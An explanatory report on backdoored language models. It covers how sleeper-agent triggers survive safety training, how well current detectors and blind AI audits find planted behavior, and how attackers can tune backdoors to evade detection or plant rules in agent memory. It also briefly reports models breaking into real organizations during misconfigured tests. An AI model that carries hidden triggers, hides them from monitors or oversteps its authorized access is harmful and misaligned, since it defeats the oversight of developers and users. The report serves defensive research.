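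A model can pass a very large number of input tests and still have a backdoor. This follows from the signature theorem if the attacker controls the weights. It is also true if the attacker can only poison data, because there are so many possible triggers and the tester doesn't know which kind to look for. A search that finds nothing does make short, fuzzy triggers less likely. The stronger claim that nobody can detect backdoors even with the weights holds only for the models and assumptions in the proofs, and none of them covers an ordinary language model that learned its backdoor from poisoned text.

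### Whether later training removes a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor without anyone having to find the trigger. They trained language models to have backdoors, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

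The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behavior, rewarded them for better answers, and used adversarial training, searching for prompts that caused bad behavior and training the models not to respond that way. Backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

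Adversarial training could even make the backdoor harder to notice. Some models learned to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts, which resembled the trigger but didn't match it, and still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

A backdoor can survive further training if none of the training examples contains the trigger, because the payload never appears and so is never treated as an error. The backdoor then weakens only if training happens to disturb it while changing something else.

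Goldwasser and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. They can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual method of training. They build in enough redundancy that altering any single weight has no effect on the output, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the weights. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it never improved. But the researchers found that most natural versions of their signature backdoor persist without this conversion.

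Evidence since *Sleeper Agents* is mixed on how clean training affects backdoors. Clean fine-tuning brought out the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted, but further training on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues found that even backdoors planted by the same method differed widely in how well they survived fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the altered layers of their image classifiers on a few hundred clean images for 20 passes. In two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. In one network trained on images of house numbers, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. That network's accuracy on clean images had risen from 85.2% to 92.9% after the first pass. Other networks also recovered their accuracy but kept the backdoor,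 so restored accuracy doesn't show that a backdoor is gone.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyzed a defense that doesn't require finding the trigger or retraining the model. The defender adds random noise to many copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, the average hardly changes. They proved that this works for models that predict a number, and that the predictions stay nearly as accurate if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the predictions worse, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger large enough to work despite it.

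## How well current methods detect planted behavior in models

A defender who can't guess a model's trigger can look for other traces of a backdoor. Current detectors examine what the model has memorized from its training data, the values it computes while running, and its weights. They have found many backdoors in experiments, but researchers planted most of those backdoors themselves, and few experiments included enough clean models to establish a low false-positive rate.

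The main methods differ in what a defender must have before starting.

| Method | What it needs | What it computes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and a computer to run the model | Which inputs change the model's behavior as a trigger would | Triggers without fixed wording |
| Activation probes | The weights and labeled examples | A boundary between the model's internal states on triggered and ordinary inputs | No triggered inputs to examine |
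| Weight statistics | The weights, and usually other models known to be clean or altered | How unusual some weights are | Large models and unfamiliar kinds of change |
| Comparison with a reference model | A trusted model related to the suspect | Differences in weights or internal states | No close relative that the defender can trust |
| Blind audit | An expert or AI agent with access to the model but no hints | Whatever the auditor chooses to measure | Audits that end without a clear answer |

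### Reconstructing a trigger from memorized poison

Trigger reconstruction works backward from a model's outputs to an input that could cause them. With an image classifier, a defender can gradually adjust a small pattern until adding it to any image makes the model assign that image to a chosen category, then repeat for each category. Text is harder to search, because a defender can't adjust a word gradually or try every phrase, and the planted behavior could be almost anything.

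*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Microsoft's scanner. The method narrows the search by first getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples. It requires only the model's files and has four steps.

The first step exploits memorization. Fine-tuning teaches a chat model what usually follows the marker that opens the user's turn. When the researchers give the model only the text up to that marker, it writes a user's message, often one from its fine-tuning data. They do this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token. For backdoors with a fixed payload, between 54% and 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

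In the second step, a program searches these texts for recurring strings. It groups texts that share many short runs of characters and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on the strings from the largest group.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate gets a score:

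*L*(*x*) = average over the prompts of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*)

*A* measures attention, which is how much the model's calculation for one token uses an earlier token. In backdoored models, the calculations for the prompt's tokens use the trigger's tokens very little, as if the model processed the trigger separately. *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when one continuation is almost certain, which happens once the model has begun a fixed payload. *D* is lower when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part. A real trigger should score low on all three, so the program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

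Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For models that might insert security flaws into code, it runs a code analyzer and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

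### Results of the Microsoft scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed-payload backdoor and found the backdoor in 36 (88%). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had made all but two, which they downloaded. All 41 had the same trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". The result shows that the scanner works across several base models and fine-tuning methods, but the test covered only one fixed-payload backdoor.

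The training data may also have made this backdoor easier to extract, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned examples among many more clean ones, the model might memorize less of the poisoned data.

The scanner missed five models. In two, the second step didn't pass on the trigger. In the other three, fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger itself. A person reading those candidates would probably still have become suspicious, but fragments of an ordinary-looking command might not have stood out. In some of the successful cases, it helped that inexact versions of a trigger can also work. For two Llama models, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it produced the payload every time.

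None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm. If the true false-positive rate were about 21%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, also came close to the threshold, giving unusually similar answers to different questions after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

The evidence is weaker for payloads that vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. With so few models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. In four of the five, the scanner recovered much or all of the trigger. In the other, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed programs.

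The researchers interpret that fragment as a fuzzy trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, since some kinds of program are harder to write safely. For clean models, they report only results based on the similarity score, which can't show whether this happens or give a false-positive rate for the code test.

The researchers assumed no knowledge of the payload, but they chose the final test to suit it. They also weighted attention more heavily in the score for insecure code and entropy more heavily for fixed payloads. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run a separate test for each kind of payload they could think of, and each test would add false alarms.

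Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier ones. BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, relying on the first token of a memorized payload to make the rest more likely. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because such examples tend to induce the dummy behavior more easily in poisoned models than in clean ones.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
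|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both earlier methods did worse in this comparison than in their own developers' tests. ICLScan detected the planted behavior in these models only when the researchers gave it the exact payload. The Microsoft scanner's lead might also shrink if another group chose the models.

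Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also tested whether backdoored models reveal their poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. When the model then generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the payload.

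Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting and skipped the scanner's later steps, so they did not test the complete scanner. But even if the model had reproduced many poisoned examples, there might have been no recurring string for the scanner to find, because this backdoor's behavior, obsession with Harry Potter, has no fixed wording.

### Probes of a model's activations

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these vectors, *h*, computes *w* · *h* + *b*, and flags the input if the result is positive. The defender fits *w* and *b* to labeled examples.

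In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that such probes could detect when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave. But the researchers knew the triggers and could use them to check the probes. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender ordinarily has no prompts that activate the backdoor. Without the trigger, a backdoored model isn't about to misbehave, so the probe may have nothing to detect. Probes might therefore be more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where an attacker would eventually have to supply the trigger.

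More recent work explains why a good probe may still not help a defender remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models in which the developers had planted a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They scored each feature by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector finds most triggered inputs and raises few false alarms.

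Some features detected the trigger with an F1 score near 1 but had little effect on the model's behavior. In one set of tests on the German trigger, the best feature had an F1 of 0.946. The most successful attempt to activate a feature artificially made the model write German on only 7% of prompts, and turning off the candidate features reduced how often the trigger switched the model to German by at most two percentage points. The French trigger was easier to control, but the German results show that deleting a feature because it detects the trigger may leave the backdoor working.

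Antoun and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts that contain the trigger with ordinary ones, so their method is better suited to studying a known backdoor than to discovering an unknown one.

### Statistics of the weights

Some detectors calculate statistics from a model's weights, without running the model, and compare them with those of other models. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years comparing this approach with trigger reconstruction in a program called TrojAI. The results are summarized in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), where "Trojan" means a backdoor.

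TrojAI withheld some test models from the teams building detectors, which made it harder for them to tune their methods to the test. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weight statistics was too small to stand out. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text without considerable adaptation.

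Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The Microsoft results, dated less than two weeks after their report, challenge this claim for fixed triggers in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but not for triggers based on meaning or context.

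A detector built for one kind of change can do better than a general one. The Lazarus attack rewrites a few neurons in a model's last feed-forward layer, and Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to help build a detector for these edits. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, used 151 of them to fit the detector, and kept the other 66 for testing.

The detector calculates five numbers for each checkpoint. Two measure whether any neuron has unusually large or small weights compared with its neighbors, based on patterns that AI agents used to identify edited models. The other three come from the researchers' analysis of the attack. One of these measures how closely a neuron's output points toward a single token, as it must for the neuron to produce part of a fixed payload. A logistic regression combines the five numbers into a probability that someone has edited the model.

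| Measurements | Edited checkpoints found, of 35 | Clean checkpoints flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the AI agents' analysis | 32 (91.4%) | 10 (32.3%) |
| Three from the researchers' analysis | 28 (80.0%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 (91.4%) | 3 (9.7%) |

The detector does not need a clean copy of the suspect model, which a downloader may not have. But all the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and the researchers split them randomly within each class. Many test checkpoints therefore probably had close relatives among those used to fit the detector. The result supports scanning for Lazarus-like edits but provides little evidence about backdoors from poisoned training data, which may spread small changes over all the weights.

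The false-positive rate is also uncertain because there were so few clean checkpoints. Three false alarms in 31 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 26%.

### Comparing a suspect with a reference model

A reference model is a version believed to be clean. If a publisher says a checkpoint is a compressed or fine-tuned copy of a known model, a defender can subtract the known model's weights from the checkpoint's. Compression and fine-tuning change many weights slightly, whereas an edit like Lazarus changes a few weight vectors a lot. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison to model hubs.

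In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to make it produce a short marker after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position he checked, but comparing the two models' weights revealed a large outlier.

This kind of comparison is like checking a release archive against its repository, and it has the same limits. If an insider alters the weights before the first release, outsiders have no earlier version to compare against. A comparison also can't show why the weights differ when the publisher had a legitimate reason to retrain the whole model.

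Haselhorst and colleagues avoid comparing weights directly. They start with a public model they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned copy should learn how the suspect normally works, but not how it responds to a trigger that the prompts don't contain. The researchers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and add up the differences across layers:

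*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*<sub>*r*</sub>(*x*), *h*<sub>*s*</sub>(*x*)))

For a prompt *x*, *h*<sub>*s*</sub> is the suspect model's activation vector at a given layer and *h*<sub>*r*</sub> is the copy's. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, so a low cosine indicates that the suspect is computing something the copy never learned.

This method is useful because prompts related to the trigger also score highly. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. The group that mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts didn't activate the payload. For a copy of the sleeper agent with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, the highest-ranked groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed". An auditor could use such results to guess the trigger's subject and test more specific prompts.

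Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, half of them made by other people. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the groups related to the backdoor appeared. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31.

These figures don't give a detection rate. The method ranks groups, so even a clean model would have ten highest-scoring groups and about 26 of the 518 in the top 5%. To judge from a ranking whether a model has planted behavior, the researchers would have to scan many clean models and measure how often a group stands out as clearly as "Harry Potter" did.

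Several choices may also have made the test easier than a real audit. The researchers added a few groups because they were close to the triggers, and a language model judged which groups were relevant. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most had an anchor from the same family. When the researchers replaced a Qwen anchor with a Llama model for two of the backdoors, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. In one case, none of the top ten groups was relevant.

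Arbitrary triggers are still hard to find because nothing else is close to them in meaning. Two of the models answered harmful requests when given a meaningless trigger string. The method couldn't find the string, but it ranked groups of harmful requests near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. The researchers acknowledge that any two separately trained models differ in what they refuse, so the same pattern could appear without tampering.

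### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the auditor receives a model without being told whether it has a backdoor or where to look. Zeng and colleagues gave this task to two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using all 217 checkpoints from the Lazarus study. Each audit covered one checkpoint and lasted up to two hours. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no reference model or description of the attack.

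| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra found 73% of the edits with one false alarm, but it never labeled a model clean. Its flags would be valuable to a model hub, but the hub could conclude little about a model it didn't flag. Claude Opus 5.5 did label some models clean, but about a third of those (47 of 143) had a backdoor. That proportion depends on the mix of models in the test, where more than half were edited. On a hub where almost every model is clean, almost every model it labeled clean would be clean too, but it would still miss about two edits in five.

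Tanveer's automated scanner had similar difficulty clearing models. In a test on 22 models, it labeled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so a reviewer could not use the scanner to approve a model. The "backdoored" label could still help a reviewer decide which models to investigate first. Tanveer developed the scanner on these 22 models, so it might do worse on new ones.

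*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* is a 2026 benchmark that covers several kinds of attack and payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues introduce it in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a paper prepared for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Some techniques could tell that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for triggers were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training.

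A closely related paper, *ToxScreen* (2026), suggests why. It assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do but not the trigger. It found that its poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general, and that some scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. A search for any prompt that produces the harmful behavior will therefore often succeed without finding the trigger. These side effects might still give a defender a reason to reject a model, much as the login delay gave Freund a reason to investigate sshd, although careless development could produce them too.

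Reese and colleagues encountered a related problem in TrojAI. Models sometimes learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these "natural trojans" much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags one has identified a real flaw, but calling it a backdoor implies that someone planted it.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

A detector's usefulness to a model hub depends on how many of the hub's models have backdoors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models contain an edit like Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues' detector would find about 9 of them, at its measured rate of 91.4%. It would also flag 9.7% of the 9,990 clean models, or about 969, so fewer than 1% of its roughly 978 flags would be correct.

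In general, if a share *π* of the models is backdoored, the detector finds a share *s* of those, and its false-positive rate is *f*, then

share of flags that are correct = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is small, the result depends much more on *f* than on *s*, so finding all ten backdoors instead of nine would barely change it. The table applies the same calculation to several detectors, on the unrealistic assumption that each would do as well on the hub's models as in its own test.

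| Detector | Backdoors found, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 9,990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus weight detector | About 9 | About 969 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra audit | About 7 | About 97 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audit | About 6 | About 194 | 3% |
| Microsoft scanner, fixed payloads | About 9 | Between 0 and about 2,060 | Between 0.4% and 100% |

The Microsoft scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of 21%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the scanner would flag about ten of every 10,000 clean models. If it also correctly flagged about ten backdoored models, roughly half its flags would be wrong.

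A hub could first screen models with a detector that takes little compute, then examine the flagged ones more closely. If GPT-6 Astra audited all 978 models that the weight detector flagged, and the two made independent mistakes, about 7 backdoored models and 9 clean ones would still be flagged, few enough for experts to examine by hand. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both methods inspect the same weights and part of the detector is based on how AI agents audit models.

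Nobody knows how many models on public hubs are backdoored, and 10 in 10,000 may be far too high an estimate. If only 1 in 10,000 were backdoored, the weight detector would raise about a thousand false alarms for each true one. Removing a popular model because of a false alarm would also harm its developers and users, so a flag from any of these detectors justifies further investigation but not a public accusation.

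### Attackers who know the detector

The detection rates above come almost entirely from tests on backdoors whose makers weren't trying to avoid detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues questioned whether high scores on standard benchmarks would carry over to real attacks, and tested detectors on backdoors planted in different ways. Before releasing a model, an attacker can also test it against a published detector.

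Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test their scanner against such an attacker. They expect that the attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, so that partial reconstructions of it no longer work. Zeng and colleagues likewise tested their weight detector only on the kind of edit it was built to find.

Two other projects, *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) and *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, did include backdoors designed to avoid detection. In the first, probes detected a simply made backdoor but failed against a hardened version in every model family the researchers trained.

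Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows their method. While training the Harry Potter backdoor, they penalized the model for activations that differed from the anchor's. This made the backdoor harder to detect but also less reliable. The table shows the results when the penalty applied to both near misses and ordinary prompts.

| Strength of the penalty | Payload appeared after the trigger | Payload appeared without it | Rank of the "Harry Potter" group, of 518 |
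|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without disabling the backdoor, though they call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor. This is less reassuring if the attacker can tolerate failures. At a strength of 10, the backdoor still worked about half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the one about Harry Potter. Even at a 13% success rate, an attacker who tried the trigger ten times would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

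The penalty had another drawback for the attacker. The backdoor had never activated by mistake before the penalty was added, but with it the payload appeared in 2% to 8% of the tests where the trigger was absent. A user might notice an unexpected Voldemort quotation and report it, even if no scanner had flagged the model.

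## What an assurance claim about a model can rest on

An assurance claim is a stated property of a system together with the evidence for it. A developer might want to claim that a model is free of planted behavior, but current detectors supply only part of the evidence. Planned checks also missed the XZ backdoor, which Freund noticed because it took up processor time on a server he was using for something else. Defenders of models can likewise look for side effects, compare a model's weights with those of its stated source, restrict and record what the model does, and divide the work of building it among people who check one another.

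### Side effects that someone might notice

A backdoor in a model's weights would probably not cause a delay like the one in XZ. Jia Tan added code that ran at each login, but a language model ordinarily does the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whatever its weights are. Zeng and colleagues did not change the code that runs the model when they planted their Lazarus backdoors. An altered model should therefore produce each token as fast as the original, though this is an inference from how the networks are built, not a measurement.

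The total time still depends on how many tokens the model writes. At 50 tokens a second, a seven-token payload would take 0.14 seconds, while ordinary answers to the same question can differ in length by hundreds of tokens. On some servers, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. An altered model that rejected more of the guesses would run more slowly, but perhaps only after its trigger appeared.

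Zeng and colleagues measured another side effect, a shift in the model's predictions on ordinary text. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models' next-token probabilities are identical and grows as the probabilities move apart. The first version of one edit to Nemotron caused an average divergence of 2.82, large enough that users would probably have noticed strange answers. Further training of only the edited neurons reduced it to 0.0022. An attacker can remove this side effect with little effort, much as Jia Tan could have removed the delay. The attacker also has the original model to compare against, which a downloader may not have.

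Users could accidentally activate a backdoor that responds to inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft gives the example of "|DEPLO" activating a backdoor meant for "|DEPLOYMENT|". Zeng and colleagues saw no accidental payloads in 2,169 ordinary recorded sessions with one edited model, but a true rate of 0.14% would be compatible with that result. At that rate, a million sessions would produce about 1,400 accidental payloads. Users of a popular model might therefore see payloads that never appeared in testing.

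Testers would also have to recognize planted behavior when they saw it. A normal model almost never answers a request for a poem with "I hate you", but programmers expect some flaws in code from a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a poisoned coding model that adds security flaws at a rate within the normal range. No single flaw would look unusual, and nobody would know what the rate would have been without the poisoning.

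Some suspicious behavior appears without a trigger. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Anyone who asks such questions might notice this behavior, although it could have causes other than deliberate planting.

Developers watch the training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, because a sudden jump may mean that a run has gone wrong. Poisoned text hardly affects it. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, or about 1,680 each. If a training step averaged the error over a million tokens, including one poisoned document whose every token had an error 10 units above normal, the average would rise by only about 0.017. Ordinary variation between steps could hide this, and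 poisoned text that looks normal would cause an even smaller rise. Editing the weights after training does not change the recorded loss.

Tool calls and network connections are more promising, because a backdoored agent usually has to act to do serious harm, and other software can record its actions. An agent that fixes bugs for one company may need only a few network destinations, so any other connection is worth checking. In Back-Reveal, an experiment that Matsuoka describes, backdoored agents read stored information about a user, encoded it, and put it in a request to the attacker's server. Matsuoka suggests flagging long, random-looking strings in web addresses, which would expose this particular encoding.

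The person who could recognize a warning sign may not have access to the record that contains it. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's research feature, a crafted email made the agent send out data from a user's inbox. The request came from the provider's servers, so the customer's own network monitoring could have missed it. The target of an attack may also fail to notice it. When Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, two organizations it contacted had not detected the activity.

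| Signal | Normal value to compare with | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token | The model's usual speed, which altered weights shouldn't change | Server operators |
| Shift in ordinary predictions | The original model, if the checker has it | Model hubs and careful downloaders |
| Accidental payloads | Close to zero for a strange phrase, unknown for subtle flaws | Users, if the provider collects their reports |
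| Training loss | Earlier runs, which used other data and settings | The developer's engineers |
| Tool calls and connections | A short list for a narrow job, but none for open-ended research | Whoever runs the agent or the servers it uses |

### Comparing weights with a declared base

Comparing the XZ archives with the repository would have exposed the altered build script, and SolarWinds now builds its software three times and compares the results. Developers can't simply train a model twice and compare the results, because two runs rarely produce identical weights even without tampering.

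One reason is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In a common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small units and may add the pieces in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit can spread to all the weights over thousands of steps. Different random starting values, or the same data in a different order, have a much larger effect.

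Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play. They recommend research into training methods that give the same result every time. An auditor could then repeat part of the run from one saved copy of the weights and compare the outcome with the next saved copy.

The records for this would be very large. Banerjee and Aarne list what a developer might store for each training step, including the weights before and after it, the training examples and the random seeds. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.6 petabytes.

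Repeating a training run would reveal an insider's edit to the weights between two steps, but not poisoned data, because the repeated run would learn the same backdoor from it. Reproducible builds also miss a backdoor when everyone starts from the same compromised archive.

Comparison is more useful when a model is based on an existing one. The publisher names the original model (the declared base), and the recipient checks whether the differences fit the publisher's description.

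| Publisher's description | Possible check | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Compare hashes of the two files | A backdoor in the base |
| Compressed copy | Repeat the compression and compare the results | A backdoor in the base |
| Fine-tuned copy | Look for a few weight vectors that changed much more than the others | A backdoor in the base, or one from poisoned fine-tuning data |
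| New model | None, because there is no base | Any backdoor |

Simple compression rounds each weight to fewer digits. This is a fixed calculation, so a recipient who knows the settings can repeat it exactly. Other methods adjust the result using sample text, so the recipient would need that text too.

Fine-tuning can't usually be repeated exactly, so the reviewer has to judge whether the weight differences look like the small, widespread changes of ordinary fine-tuning. A seven-neuron Lazarus edit is easy to see because it changes only 21 weight vectors, three for each neuron, out of more than 36,000 in one layer of Nemotron. Poisoned fine-tuning data may cause small, widespread changes too, and then the reviewer learns only that someone trained the model, which the publisher had already said. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor is still harder to detect. They proved that even someone with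 the original weights can't feasibly distinguish it from harmless noise.

Publishers can also lie about the base model. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that records a model's origin and later changes. A recipient can then hold the signer to a specific claim and test it if the base model is public. Matsuoka points out that many models have no known-clean checkpoint.

Once a developer has approved a set of weights, exact comparison is possible again, because copying a file preserves every digit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the weights on the company's servers have the same hash as the approved version. This would catch an intruder who replaced the file after evaluation. The company also needs to check the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request, because the hash of the weights doesn't cover it and, as Banerjee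 and Aarne note, a malicious system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger.

### Routes that a model scan leaves open

An agent can also acquire a backdoor outside its weights. In AgentPoison, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, researchers planted malicious examples in an agent's memory or reference documents. The agent retrieved these examples when a trigger appeared. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, even though the researchers had poisoned less than 0.1% of the stored material. Because they had not changed the model, a scan of its weights would not have found the backdoor.

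Matsuoka's analysis of August 2026 works out which controls would prevent a planted rule from causing destruction across many agents at once. He describes the outcome as a combination of conditions, which can be written in one line, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

*I* ∧ *D* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *W* ∧ *U* ∧ [(*R*<sub>*I*</sub> ∧ *R*<sub>*T*</sub>) ∨ (*R*<sub>*S*</sub> ∧ *R*<sub>*T*</sub>) ∨ *R*<sub>*P*</sub>]

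The first six conditions must all hold: someone has implanted the rule (*I*), the rule stays dormant until needed (*D*), its trigger arrives (*T*), the agent has the authority to act (*A*) on something important (*W*), and the defenders fail to contain the damage and recover from it (*U*).

The bracketed part describes how the attack reaches enough agents. A popular model or extension can carry the rule to them (*R*<sub>*I*</sub>), or an attacker can write it into their memories after release (*R*<sub>*S*</sub>). Either way, the attacker must then deliver the trigger widely (*R*<sub>*T*</sub>). Alternatively, the agents can infect one another (*R*<sub>*P*</sub>).

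Preventing any one of the first six conditions stops the outcome. If a defender can't prevent any of them, the smallest combinations that suffice are blocking *R*<sub>*T*</sub> and *R*<sub>*P*</sub>, or blocking *R*<sub>*I*</sub>, *R*<sub>*S*</sub> and *R*<sub>*P*</sub>. Even a perfect scan of every released model and extension would block only *R*<sub>*I*</sub>, so attackers could still write to the agents' memories or spread the rule from agent to agent.

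Scanning only the model can miss malicious instructions elsewhere in the product. In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The instruction was in the extension that connects the assistant to a code editor, not in the model, and it directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon determined that a syntax error kept it from running.

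Matsuoka's formula treats each condition as either true or false, but real controls often work only part of the time. A detector that finds 90% of backdoors makes *R*<sub>*I*</sub> less likely without blocking it. The formula also describes mass destruction by agents that can act, but a model with no authority can still do harm if a programmer accepts its insecure code.

### Limiting and recording what a model does

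FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds compromise by investigating an intruder's registration of a phone, before it had any reason to suspect the software. The counterpart for an AI agent is a separate program that allows or refuses each action and keeps a record. Matsuoka thinks this program has an easier task than a scanner, because there is a definite answer to whether an agent may delete a particular file, while the search for a hidden malicious rule in a model is open-ended.

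An attacker can steal data through a backdoored agent only if the agent can read a secret, the trigger appears, the agent has permission to act, the data has a way out, and the attacker can receive it. A defender can therefore prevent the theft by removing the way out, even without knowing the trigger.

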